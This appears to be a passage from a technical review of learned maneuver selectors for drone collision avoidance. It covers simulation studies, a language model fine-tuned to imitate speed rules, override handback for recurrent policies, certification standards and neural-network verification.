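Suppose both aircraft fly level at the same altitude, and the software predicts that the intruder will pass 10 metres to the drone's left. The first rule moves the drone 30 metres to the right. If the estimate is wrong and the intruder passes 30 metres to the right of the drone's original path, the drone has moved into its way. The second rule moves the drone 30 metres down, which keeps it clear whichever side the intruder passes on.

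Callari and colleagues simulated 10,000 encounters with helicopters, fixed-wing aircraft, ultralights and hot-air balloons. They used an exact model of the drone's flight controller and reproduced its sensor errors. For most aircraft, a collision meant coming within 7 metres horizontally and 3.5 metres vertically. They ran each encounter with and without the maneuver and calculated the risk ratio, which is the number of collisions with the maneuver divided by the number without it (980).

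| Rule | Collisions prevented | Not prevented | Newly caused | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the predicted position | 947 | 33 | 48 | 8.27% |
| Away from the plane | 955 | 25 | 9 | 3.47% |

The two rules prevented almost the same number of collisions and differed mainly in how many they caused. The first rule caused more than half of the collisions in its total.

Including balloons lowers both risk ratios, because balloons account for 566 of the 980 collisions without a maneuver and each rule prevented all but one of these. Without the balloons, the ratios are 19.3 and 8.0 percent. Callari and colleagues did not weight the aircraft types by how common they are, so the overall ratios do not predict the risk in any particular airspace.

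The ranking also depends on how much room the drone has. When Callari and colleagues halved the vertical room to 15 metres and kept 30 metres to each side, the first rule had a risk ratio of 8.8 percent and the second 12.7 percent. The second rule usually picks a nearly vertical direction, so it lost half of its displacement in most encounters. The researchers conclude that a selector should account for how far the drone can actually move in each direction.

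Neither rule chooses from a verified list, and DAIDALUS could not provide a useful one with the DO-365 thresholds. Those thresholds require 4,000 feet (about 1,200 metres) between aircraft at similar altitudes, so an intruder first detected within a kilometre at the drone's own altitude is already too close. A smaller well-clear volume would solve this problem, but DAIDALUS would still compute its maneuver ranges from the same poor distance estimates and could label the wrong turn as conflict-free unless its buffer covered the error. A large enough buffer would probably block more horizontal maneuvers than vertical ones and so push any selector toward the second rule's choice.

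### Avoiding traffic and getting back to the route

Amazon's drone returns to its route on a timer. *Including intent in detect-and-avoid systems for remotely piloted aircraft systems* (Stroeve and Kroon, 2025) simulated encounters in which the return depends on the traffic guidance. It compared ACAS Xu with a route planner developed at the Dutch laboratory NLR, using pairs of unmanned aircraft on collision courses at the same altitude.

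To help aircraft remain well clear, ACAS Xu provides bands of headings to avoid, as DAIDALUS does, and leaves the choice of heading to a pilot. In the simulations, a pilot model made this choice. According to Stroeve and colleagues, who used the same simulator in their later study, the model turns to the nearest edge of the band and turns back toward the original course whenever the bands allow it.

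In some encounters, this rule never let the aircraft pass each other. Stroeve and Kroon describe two aircraft flying at 120 knots on courses 45 degrees apart. The one that follows the guidance turns left, away from the intruder. When the bands clear, it turns back, the conflict returns, and it turns left again. Stroeve and Kroon call this endless activity without progress "livelock". By the end of the simulation, the aircraft's additional flight distance was 15.5 kilometres, which includes any extra distance flown and the distance from its final position to the end of its planned path.

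The geometry explains why turning left works so badly. At equal speeds, the aircraft approach each other at 240 knots times the sine of half the angle between their courses. At 45 degrees, that is 92 knots. A left turn of 20 degrees reduces this to 52 knots, so the encounter lasts longer. If the turn makes the courses parallel, the aircraft stop moving relative to each other and the encounter doesn't end. A right turn of 20 degrees raises the closing speed to 129 knots and takes the aircraft behind the intruder.

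The routes from NLR's planner usually passed behind the other aircraft. The planner builds each route from ten-second steps that go straight ahead or turn 20 degrees left or right. It gives each route a penalty that increases with the route's length and with the risk of coming close to another aircraft. It then finds the route with the lowest penalty using A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising partial routes first. Because the planner works out the route all the way to the destination, the penalty for a detour includes the way back.

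The next table combines scenarios with sensor errors, varying pilot delays or both, with 8,000 simulation runs for each system.

| | ACAS Xu with pilot model | Route planner |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a loss of well clear | 24.65% | 0% |
| Runs with a near mid-air collision | 0.15% | 0% |
| Average additional flight distance per encounter | 8.5 km | 0.9 km |

ACAS Xu was also sensitive to response delays. With sensor errors and only one aircraft following the guidance, well clear was lost in 27 percent of runs when that aircraft responded after 1 second and in 51 percent when it responded after 12 seconds.

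The planner had several advantages in this comparison. It knew both aircraft's planned routes, which the aircraft shared instantly and without transmission errors, and it began acting about 190 seconds before the aircraft would have met, compared with about 100 seconds for ACAS Xu. The pilot model also made ACAS Xu look worse. Stroeve and Kroon note that earlier simulations with human pilots produced no livelock, although some pilots lost well clear by returning to their route too soon. The 8,000 runs also repeat only eight encounters.

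The planner has no verified set. An earlier version gave an infinite penalty to any route that came closer than a safe distance, but Stroeve and Kroon removed this rule because the planner kept the aircraft far enough apart without it. Their planner penalises close approaches but does not forbid them, so the absence of losses in the tests does not guarantee that none will occur.

Stroeve and colleagues then showed videos of both systems to nine professional remote pilots. Eight preferred the route guidance and one had no preference. The pilots gave it significantly higher scores for trust and competence, and perceived less risk. But they watched only two encounters, and in both the simulated pilot following ACAS Xu turned back and forth. The remote pilots may have been judging that behaviour as much as the bands.

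The pilot model's rule is close to DAIDALUS's default, which also suggests the nearest conflict-free value, so a selector that follows this default and turns back whenever the original course becomes conflict-free could get stuck in the same way, even though every heading it chose was conflict-free. Requiring a conflict-free return, as ICAROUS does, would not prevent this if the two aircraft ended up flying parallel at the same speed, because the return could stay blocked for as long as both held their course.

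NASA has also developed a hand-written rule that takes into account the cost of getting back to the flight plan. *Route-Recapturing State-Based Horizontal Maneuver Strategy for Automated Detect-and-Avoid* describes the method, which gives the autopilot a single turn. Its developers tested it in simulated encounters with one intruder that flies straight.

A network can learn the same task, but it may not do it better. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for UAS Conflict-Avoidance Maneuvers with Flight-Path Recapture* (2026 preprint, not peer-reviewed) compares a trained policy that generates its own maneuvers with a conventional, hand-written path-stretch algorithm, which lengthens the route to avoid the intruder. The two methods performed about equally well, with minor differences in separation and efficiency.

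The network also learned a type of maneuver that the hand-written method cannot produce unless a programmer adds it. Training may therefore be useful even if the network is never used in flight, because engineers could study its maneuvers and add the good ones to a rule they can read and check.

### A language model that imitates a rule

Sharifi, Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction*, used a language model as the selector. At each step, their software gives the model a text description of the drone's speed, its next waypoint and the two closest drones ahead, and the model outputs "accelerate", "hold" or "decelerate". The drones follow fixed routes that cross and merge, so they can avoid each other only by changing speed.

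Sharifi and colleagues took Qwen-Math-7B, a model trained for mathematical reasoning, and trained it further on more than 38,000 examples, which they generated by using hand-written rules to fly simulated drones. One version of the model learned to imitate the rules' answers. Another produced four answers to each description and learned from a reward that was higher for answers matching the rules' answers. On new examples, the original model matched the rules' answers 27 percent of the time, the imitating version 88 percent, and the reward-trained version 53 percent.

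They then let the models fly ten drones in traffic with other drones that followed the rules. The table gives the average number of near mid-air collisions per simulation and, in brackets, the share of model-controlled drones that had none.

| Traffic scenario | Original model | Imitation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 (12%) | 1.0 (77%) | 1.7 (57%) |
| B | 3.4 (20%) | 1.9 (62%) | 3.0 (27%) |
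| C | 4.0 (5%) | 1.9 (52%) | 2.3 (42%) |

Imitation helped a great deal, but even the best model is far from safe enough to fly. Errors also add up over a flight. If errors were independent, a model that is right 88 percent of the time would make ten correct decisions in a row only about 28 percent of the time, although many wrong decisions would do no harm.

Sharifi and colleagues do not report an important baseline, which is how well the hand-written rules the model learned from would have done if they had controlled all the drones. They count only near collisions that involve at least one drone under the model's control, and they leave a comparison with rule-based methods to future work. Without that comparison, the results show that fine-tuning improves a language model, but not whether the model does better than the rules.

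In the third scenario, the reward-trained drones averaged 0.6 near collisions with each other per simulation, compared with 0.8 among the imitating drones. But they averaged 1.7 with rule-following drones, compared with 1.1 for the imitating drones. This could be because copies of the reward-trained policy learned to coordinate only with each other. It could also be chance, since there were only ten simulations per scenario and the results varied widely between them.

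A verified filter would have to check the target speed that each of the model's three answers leads to, not just approve or reject the answer itself, because safety depends on that speed. In the crossing encounter between two drones described earlier, an ownship flying at 14 m/s is free of conflict, but slowing to 10 m/s puts it on a collision course. If the drone may only change speed, the filter would also have no safe option left once every available speed led to a conflict.

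Sharifi and colleagues mention earlier work on air traffic control that is closer to NASA's design. In these systems, an existing solver computes possible resolutions, and the language model only filters or ranks them. This preserves the solver's guarantees and gives the model a task that suits it, such as applying preferences that a controller states in ordinary language. Speed would still be a problem with many aircraft. The model that Sharifi and colleagues used needs about 0.2 seconds per drone for a short answer, so one copy would take about two seconds for ten drones.

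### Handing control back to a network with memory

In the experiments so far, the selector stays in control throughout. In practice, a pilot or safety system may take over for a few seconds and then hand control back. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) found that such an override can make later collisions more likely when the learned policy has a memory (*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*).

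Their policy is a recurrent neural network, which carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next as memory. It flies a simulated drone to a destination across a 20-metre square with ten moving intruders. The drone receives reports on at most three intruders, often delayed or missing, and its destination is visible for only half a second in every four and a half seconds. The policy therefore needs memory, and a network without it reached the destination in about 10 percent of flights, even with three intruders.

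During an override, a supervisor flies the drone while the network keeps observing and updating its memory. To measure the effect of overrides, Conrad and colleagues simulated each flight twice from the same starting conditions, once with an override and once without. In 15 percent of the pairs, only the flight with the override later ended in a collision, and in 23 percent, only the flight without it reached its destination. They excluded pairs with a collision during the override or in the first 1.5 seconds after it, so the supervisor's mistakes should not explain much of these differences.

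These figures overstate the net harm because both measures count only the flights that were harmed. In crowded airspace, any change of path will harm some flights and help others.

In a second test, Conrad and colleagues isolated the role of memory by taking the hidden state from an interrupted flight at the moment of handback and inserting it into the matching uninterrupted flight. The drone's position and current observation stayed the same, but the collision rate increased by 4.6%. The altered memory therefore does some harm by itself, in addition to the harm from the changed flight path.

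### Why an override affects memory

The network in this experiment is a long short-term memory network (LSTM). At each step, it multiplies its stored values by numbers between 0 and 1, which determine how much it keeps, and then adds new content. In simplified form:

new memory = *f* × old memory + new content

If *f* were always 0.95 (an invented value), 77 percent of the original memory would remain after 5 steps, 60 percent after 10 and 36 percent after 20. The longer an override lasts, the more of the memory comes from flying that the network did not control. This content can still be accurate, but the network mostly learned to interpret memories produced by its own actions, so it may react badly to a history in which the drone turned left when the network had selected a right turn.

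In the experiment, a single long override did more damage than several short ones, even when the total time was the same. Each step lasts a tenth of a second.

| Overrides | Total time | Flights that failed only with the override |
|---|---|---|
| Four of 0.5 s | 2 s | about 30% |
| Two of 1 s | 2 s | about 37% |
| Three of 1 s | 3 s | about 35% |
| One of 2 s | 2 s | 48% |

When Conrad and colleagues gave both copies of the network identical observations after handback, old differences in memory faded, as expected. The differences faded much more slowly when each copy flew its own simulated flight. The altered memory leads to a different command, which puts the drone on a different path, where its observations differ and alter the memory again.

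Erasing the network's memory at handback made matters worse, because it also removed information about the intruders and the destination. Hiding or freezing the observations during the override did not reliably help either.

Conrad and colleagues reduced collisions after overrides by giving the network two more inputs: the action it had just proposed, and a flag showing whether a supervisor had replaced that action. They tried three ways of connecting these inputs to the network's memory. The share of pairs with a collision only after an override fell from 15 percent to between 4 and 6 percent, and the best design reduced it by about 74 percent. The original network had also been trained with overrides, so exposure to them in training was not enough.

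The improvement was less consistent in the tests that most resemble detect and avoid. In these tests, a supervisor took over whenever an intruder came within 2 metres and handed back control once all intruders were more than 3 metres away. With the original network, about 47 percent of pairs failed only with the override. Two of the new designs reduced this to 24 and 29 percent, but the third, which keeps a separate memory for overrides, helped little. All the tests used simplified two-dimensional flight, so the percentages are weak evidence about real aircraft.

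### Why NASA's selector would react differently

The network that Balachandran and colleagues trained has no hidden state and uses only the intruder's current position and velocity. An override may leave the drone in a worse position, but it doesn't change how the network responds to that position. Conrad and colleagues likewise exclude short-horizon avoidance from the handback problem when the software can compute a new maneuver from current traffic estimates.

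A selector can work without memory only because a separate program tracks the traffic. If a sensor misses an intruder for a second, the tracking program can estimate where the intruder is now. The program stores information about the intruder's movement, which stays useful whoever flies the ownship. The handback problem arises when a network mixes this information with predictions about its own future actions.

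Some remedies for switching between maneuvers give the selector a memory. A rule that keeps the last maneuver while it remains conflict-free has to store that maneuver, which may no longer make sense after an override. But engineers can see the stored maneuver and clear it without losing information about the traffic. This would be harder with a recurrent selector.

If a program restricts a recurrent selector to the conflict-free list, the guarantee for a single maneuver holds even when the selector's memory is disturbed. The selector might still choose poorly, for example by taking longer detours or changing direction repeatedly, which could leave it with no conflict-free maneuvers later in the encounter.

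The handback problem could also affect the mission software that ICAROUS overrides during a conflict. If that software were a recurrent network, it would be in the same position as the policy in the Cranfield experiment, and the mission could be badly disturbed after a verified avoidance maneuver.

### Learning to rely on a safety layer

A safety layer that operates during training can affect even a policy without memory. The policy may never learn to avoid dangerous choices because it never experiences their consequences.

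Suppose that in a head-on encounter, a climb earns a reward of 600 and a speed change earns −1,000 because the drone fails to stay well clear of the other aircraft. Training will favour the climb. But if a added layer replaces every unsafe speed change with a climb, and the training program credits the reward to the network's original choice, both choices earn 600 and training no longer favours the climb. The network will then perform perfectly with the layer in place, but may choose the speed change half the time without it.

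Masking has a similar effect. If a filter removes the speed change before the network chooses, the drone never flies it, so training provides no direct evidence of how bad it is.

It matters whether engineers add a filter before or after training the network. The NASA network apparently learned to avoid speed changes in head-on encounters while training without a filter. If engineers then added one, this learned behaviour would remain as a second, weaker form of protection. A network trained with the filter might not learn the behaviour, but it would avoid losses of well clear during training. That matters little in simulation but a great deal on a real aircraft.

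A designer can reduce the dependence by subtracting a penalty from the reward each time the layer intervenes. If the penalty in the example were 100, a replaced speed change would earn 500 instead of 600, and the network would again learn to choose the climb. But the penalty also discourages the network from trying maneuvers near the edge of the safe set, where the most efficient ones often lie.

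As a different precaution, Conrad and colleagues excluded every step flown by a supervisor from the direct update to the policy's choices, so the network received no credit for actions it had not carried out. The steps before an override still receive credit for what happens later, including a rescue by the supervisor. If overrides always came just in time to prevent a collision, the network could learn that approaching other aircraft is fairly harmless.

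The policies were unlikely to learn to depend on the overrides during training, because the overrides came at random times and some supervisors steered toward other aircraft. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a policy would come to depend on a detect-and-avoid system, which intervenes precisely when danger is near.

Engineers can test whether the policy depends on the layer by comparing the number of losses of well clear in simulation with the layer on and off. They can also count how often the layer replaces the policy's choice. If replacements are still frequent at the end of training, the policy is relying on the layer for avoidance.

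Some dependence on DAIDALUS's list is acceptable in a selector that always chooses from it, since the list is a permanent part of the design. The dependence becomes a problem when the list is empty and the software offers recovery maneuvers instead, because a network trained only on conflict-free options has not been trained to choose between recovery maneuvers.

### What applies to selection from a verified list

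A verified list would have prevented only some of the failures in these experiments. When the language model chose to accelerate toward another drone, a filter could have removed that option, as long as a conflict-free speed remained. The collisions caused by Amazon's first rule came from wrong estimates of the intruder's position. Unless DAIDALUS allowed for errors of that size, it could put the same harmful maneuver on its list. The collision rates in the two studies therefore can't be used as estimates for a selector that chooses among verified ranges.

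The findings about what information a selector needs apply more directly. Amazon's ranking reversed when the vertical room shrank, and the same could happen to a learned preference for climbing rather than turning. NASA's network would not detect such a change, because it receives neither the ranges nor the altitude limits. The bands indicate which headings are conflict-free but not which of them lead efficiently back to the route. Any selector, whether a network, a search algorithm or a person, has to get this information from the flight plan.

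The experiments give little evidence that the selector has to be learned. The trained policy in the 2026 preprint only matched a hand-written method, and the language model's task was to imitate one. NLR's planner performed well without learning, though it had more information than ACAS Xu. None of these studies compares a learned selector with a simple rule when both choose from the same verified list. In such a comparison, every conflict-free maneuver would have the same guarantee, so learning could help only by shortening detours, reducing changes of direction, or making encounters in which the list becomes empty less frequent.

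## What must be shown before a learned selector may fly?

A learned selector may be easier to approve than a learned autopilot because a verified guidance program limits what it can do. If every maneuver the selector can choose is conflict-free, a bad choice seems to waste time without endangering anyone, so the selector might need less scrutiny than the guidance program. This argument holds only if choosing badly among conflict-free maneuvers can't cause an accident.

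### The case for a lower assurance level

Aviation authorities demand more rigorous development where a failure would do more harm. Aircraft software has five design assurance levels (DALs), from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. Developers normally trace the code back to written requirements. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA about a draft standard for machine learning, explains that this fails for a learned model because a machine produces the detailed design, and nobody can trace it directly to what the function is supposed to do.

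The two-program design can avoid this problem. SAE's development guideline ARP4754A allows a lower level for one function if an accident would also require a second, independent function to fail. For a catastrophic accident, one function can have level A and the other level C. In this design, DAIDALUS and the filter that enforces its list would have level A, and the selector level C. An unsafe command could reach the autopilot only if the selector proposed it and the filter let it through.

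However, the guideline also considers what each function can cause by failing alone. A selector can cause several kinds of trouble while the filter works perfectly:

| What a bad selector might do | Does the filter prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Choose a value in a conflict band | Yes |
| Combine two safe changes into an unsafe one | Yes, if it checks the whole command |
| Cross a geofence | Only if the list accounts for geofences |
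| Use up the conflict-free options | No |
| Switch maneuvers until it is too late to turn | No |
| Make the same speed change as the other aircraft | No |

In the head-on example, the selector had no safe speeds or turns left after six seconds, although DAIDALUS had labelled every choice correctly. The argument for a lower level therefore applies to the first two rows but not the last three.

The selector might still qualify for a lower level if running out of options rarely led to a collision. A drone with a separate collision avoidance system has another layer of protection after it loses well clear. Even among near mid-air collisions, fewer than one in ten leads to an actual collision, according to an estimate that Katz and colleagues cite. A safety assessment has to show how much protection remains after the selector runs out of options.

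### Standards for the guidance and the filter

DO-365 covers the guidance. Unmanned Airspace reported that the FAA adopted the current edition, DO-365C Change 1, through order TSO-C211a, which took effect on 26 February 2026. The next revision, DO-365D, which RTCA (2026) planned to publish in December 2026, adds a class of equipment for ACAS Xr, the version of ACAS X for helicopters and air taxis.

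DO-365 originally left the choice of maneuver to the pilot. The committee's work plan for 2026 includes no project on learned functions or on software that chooses among bands, so meeting DO-365 would support approval of the guidance but provide little evidence about the selector. According to the plan, guidance for smaller drones may have to account for airspace restrictions, terrain and obstacles. If the list of maneuvers did so, the selector could no longer choose one that crosses a geofence.

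ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021), which covers runtime assurance, fits the design more closely. It uses the term "complex function" for any component that has not gone through accepted aviation design assurance, and gives machine learning as an example. The learned selector would be the complex function, and the filter would be part of the safety monitor. DAIDALUS could supply the recovery function, which takes over when the monitor rejects a command.

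The monitor and the recovery function must meet the assurance level that the safety assessment requires, but the complex function need not. ASTM also intends the design to let developers upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval, which would make retraining a learned selector much easier.

But F3269 requires more than a check of each maneuver. The designer sets bounds within which the aircraft stays safe, and any violation of them counts as a failure of the runtime assurance system. If staying well clear is the bound, a flight that runs out of conflict-free maneuvers and loses well clear violates it, even if the monitor approved every command. The standard also limits the system's coverage to conditions in which both the monitor and the recovery function work. An applicant would therefore have to show that the monitor intervenes while DAIDALUS can still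 find a conflict-free maneuver.

Following F3269 does not guarantee approval. ASTM acknowledged in 2021 that no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with complex functions. An FAA employee co-wrote a paper with Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues on the reasoning behind the revision, but that does not mean the agency accepts the standard for a particular aircraft.

### Standards for the learned part

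The draft standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart, addresses learning directly, but its first issue would exclude NASA's selector. The August 2025 draft covered only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. The two organizations left reinforcement learning to a second issue and capped the first at DAL C, the lowest level that ARP4754A would allow for the selector if the accident were catastrophic. If the safety assessment found that the selector could by itself cause a serious accident and assigned it level B, the draft could not be used.

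The first issue is also late. The two organisations had aimed for June 2026, but in October the page for EUROCAE's AI working group, *WG-114*, still listed a draft with a target date of 31 December. The group plans to publish a report in June 2027 on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

A developer might bring a selector within the scope of the first issue by training it to imitate a good rule or optimiser, as Sharifi and colleagues did with their language model. This would satisfy the condition on the training method, but the developer would still have to show that the examples were good and covered the encounters the drone will meet. Imitating a policy trained by reinforcement learning might only move the problem into the examples.

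In Europe, approval also depends on how much a person supervises the system. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) distinguishes AI that assists people (Level 1), AI that acts automatically under human oversight (Level 2) and AI that operates with little or no human intervention in real time (Level 3). A selector that an operator can override would probably count as Level 2, but it would look more like Level 3 if it had to keep choosing maneuvers after the radio link dropped.

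EASA's first proposed rules on AI, published in November 2025, cover Levels 1 and 2. They include supervised and unsupervised learning but leave reinforcement learning for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that in September 2026 EASA had yet to respond to the public comments. EASA plans a second proposal that would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) has also published a draft concept paper that extends its guidance to reinforcement learning and Level 3, but this guidance is not yet a rule.

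EASA accepts a version of the two-program argument for AI tools that aviation organisations use in their work. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification. But this principle doesn't automatically extend to software that runs in flight, and DAIDALUS verifies only part of what matters about the selector's output.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates systems that stop learning before deployment from those that continue to learn in service. NASA's network is in the first group, which is easier to assess because the weights stay fixed. But the roadmap is a plan for developing methods and doesn't set a test for a selector to pass. The FAA's proposed rule for drone flights beyond the operator's line of sight would let manufacturers declare that they comply with standards the agency has accepted. A manufacturer with a learned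 selector would still need an accepted standard to comply with.

As of late 2026, a selector trained by reinforcement learning has no standard route to approval in the United States or Europe. A developer would have to agree with the authority on the evidence for each case. EASA already applies its earlier guidance to AI projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a specific product. A short hand-written rule would avoid most of this work, so a developer needs a good reason to prefer a learned selector.

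### Simulation with realistic encounters

Since the proofs do not cover whole flights, simulation would have to provide much of the evidence. NASA's training encounters, each with a single intruder, would be too simple for this.

Developers of collision avoidance systems generate test cases from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft behave near each other. Katz and colleagues describe models built from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. One part of each model samples the aircraft's starting positions and speeds, and another changes their motion step by step. The simulated intruders therefore violate DAIDALUS's assumption of straight flight, by turning and climbing, about as often as real aircraft do. Separate models exist for small drones, air ambulances, gliders and balloons, though data on new types of aircraft are scarce.

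The main result is the risk ratio. Earlier simulations estimated that TCAS reduces the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it and about 62 if both do, which corresponds to risk ratios of 12.5 and 1.6 percent. Simulation has been used before to support approval of detect and avoid (DAA) equipment. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2022) simulated encounters to support the FAA's safety assessment and its order on DAA equipment.

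Estimating the rate of a rare failure takes many simulations. If 30,000 randomly drawn encounters end without a near mid-air collision, the true rate is below 1 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence. Importance sampling reduces the number needed by simulating dangerous encounters more often and giving each one less weight. Suppose that 1 encounter in 1,000 leaves the drone without a safe speed change, and 20 out of 10,000 simulations of such encounters end in a near collision. These encounters contribute 0.001 × 0.002, or 2 in a million, to the overall risk. With ordinary random sampling, engineers would need to simulate about 500,000 encounters to see one such failure.

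Simulation can also test the argument for giving the learned selector a lower assurance level. Engineers could run the same encounters with the learned selector, with one that picks from the list at random, and with one that makes the most harmful choices the list allows. If the risk ratios were 5, 6 and 7 percent (invented figures), the list would provide nearly all the protection, and a low level for the selector would be reasonable. If the harmful selector raised the ratio to 40 percent, safety would depend on good choices, and the selector would need a higher level.

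Engineers could look for harmful choices with adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely ways for a system to fail. The method usually controls the system's surroundings, but here it could also control the selector. It might miss the worst sequence, so finding no failures would not prove that none exist.

### Flight tests and records from service

Flight tests cannot replace these simulations because they include too few encounters. The ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters during development. Even if these had been a random sample and none had failed, they would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 1.1 percent. The team used them mainly to check and improve the simulator. It then flew the system around the United States for nine months and found that the traffic alerts and tracking software needed changes.

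Tests of a learned selector should therefore measure whatever must be assumed in simulation, such as sensor errors, response delays and the turn rate the drone achieves. They should also include several intruders. Reliable Robotics has flown a Cessna 208B against several intruders near Hollister Airport, partly to collect data for the ACAS Xr standard.

Once the selector is in service, the filter can record the traffic data, the list, the selector's choice and the command sent to the autopilot. If a command is not on the list, the filter has failed. If the list is reduced to one type of maneuver more often than before, that could reveal a problem before any aircraft loses well clear. TCAS and ACAS X already broadcast a report whenever they tell a pilot to maneuver, and authorities analyse these reports to find faults. EASA suggests asking applicants how they will detect declining performance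 and changes in operating data after deployment.

Retraining the selector would affect some of this evidence but not all of it:

| Evidence | Repeat after retraining? |
|---|---|
| Proofs about the conflict-free ranges | No |
| Tests of the filter | No |
| Flight data that validate the simulator | Only if the new selector flies differently enough |
| Risk ratios from simulation | Yes |
| Formal checks of the network | Yes |

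The easy upgrades that ASTM describes would therefore be easy only if the approval did not rely on the selector to make good choices.

### Checking one property of the network

A neural-network verifier can prove that a statement holds for every input in a region. Suppose an engineer wants to show that NASA's network never chooses a speed change in a nearly head-on encounter. The engineer first describes these encounters with a range for each of the six inputs. For example, the intruder might be 100 to 300 metres ahead, at most 5 metres to either side and 2 metres above or below, and approaching at 15 to 25 m/s with almost no sideways or vertical motion.

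If *X* is this region and *y* stands for the network's scores, the property is:

For every *x* in *X*, y_speed(x) < max(y_track(x), y_altitude(x), y_vertical speed(x))

The verifier looks for an input that breaks the property:

1. It calculates the lowest and highest value that each hidden unit could have for inputs in *X*.
2. It uses these limits to calculate how far the speed score could rise relative to the others.
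3. If another score is always higher, the property holds.
4. If the limits are too loose to tell, it divides the region into smaller parts, or considers separately the cases in which a unit is on or off, and repeats the calculation.
5. If it finds an input for which speed has the highest score, it returns that input as a counterexample.

A tiny network shows why dividing the problem helps. Let the only input *x* lie between −1 and 1, and let the two hidden units be max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Suppose the altitude score exceeds the speed score by

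1.5 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x)

Each unit can reach 1, so the first calculation gives a lowest possible lead of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which is inconclusive. But the units can't both be on. The second is zero when *x* is positive and the first is zero when *x* is negative, so the lead is always at least 0.5 and altitude always wins.

NASA's network has 40 hidden units, each on or off, so it has at most 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) combinations. In a small region, many units never change state, so a verifier has to consider far fewer.

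Researchers trained neural networks to replace the large score tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system, and Katz and colleagues describe these networks as one of the first applications of neural-network verification. One property they give as an example is that the network must always advise a climb when both aircraft are in level flight and the intruder is below. Reluplex, a verifier from 2017, checked ACAS Xu networks with 300 hidden units each, and some checks took hours. Newer tools, such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN, can handle much larger networks and should easily be able to check NASA's 40 units.

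Writing a useful property may be harder than proving it. Because the six inputs leave out the ownship's velocity, one region of the input space can contain encounters that need different maneuvers. NASA also trained separate policies for different intercept distances, and engineers would have to check each policy and the program that switches between them. If the software draws maneuvers at random, it could still choose a speed change when an altitude change scores higher, so engineers would have to prove a minimum gap between the two scores. If the altitude score is always at least 7 higher than the speed score, the probability of a speed change stays below 0.1 percent.

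The filter that removes saturated dimensions would prevent the same mistake more simply than a formal check. Formal checks seem more useful for faults that the filter allows, such as a choice that changes with slight sensor noise. A network that uses more than one type of maneuver must switch between them somewhere, so its choice can't be steady everywhere, but a verifier could show that it is steady across the most common encounters.

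### Whether the split is enough

Balachandran and colleagues treat separating guidance from selection as enough to preserve each maneuver's formal properties, regardless of what selects it. ASTM similarly expects runtime assurance to help authorities accept functions that are hard to certify by traditional methods. Supporters of this approach could also point out that DO-365 lets pilots choose from the bands without proof that they will choose well. However, pilots are trained and can talk to controllers, whereas a fault in a learned selector would affect every drone that carries it.

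Other researchers ask for evidence about the closed loop, meaning how the guidance, the selector and the aircraft affect each other over time. Jeannin and colleagues considered safety for a limited time insufficient for ACAS X, and Slagel and colleagues require proof that the trusted controller keeps the aircraft safe for as long as it flies. Katz and colleagues expect that certifying systems with neural networks will require new processes that consider the whole system.

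A complete proof of the closed loop would be a stricter standard than existing systems had to meet. TCAS and ACAS X gained acceptance largely through simulation, flight tests and expert review, and TCAS also has a long service record. Demanding such a proof only because a network makes the choice would be hard to justify. But developers did have to show how well these systems performed over whole encounters, and no one has yet shown this for NASA's selector. A regulator could reasonably accept the DAIDALUS proofs as evidence about each maneuver and still require risk ratios for the selector and guidance together. If the harmful selector in those simulations caused many more near collisions, the developer would have to improve the list so that it always leaves the aircraft a way to escape, or scrutinize the selector as closely as the guidance.
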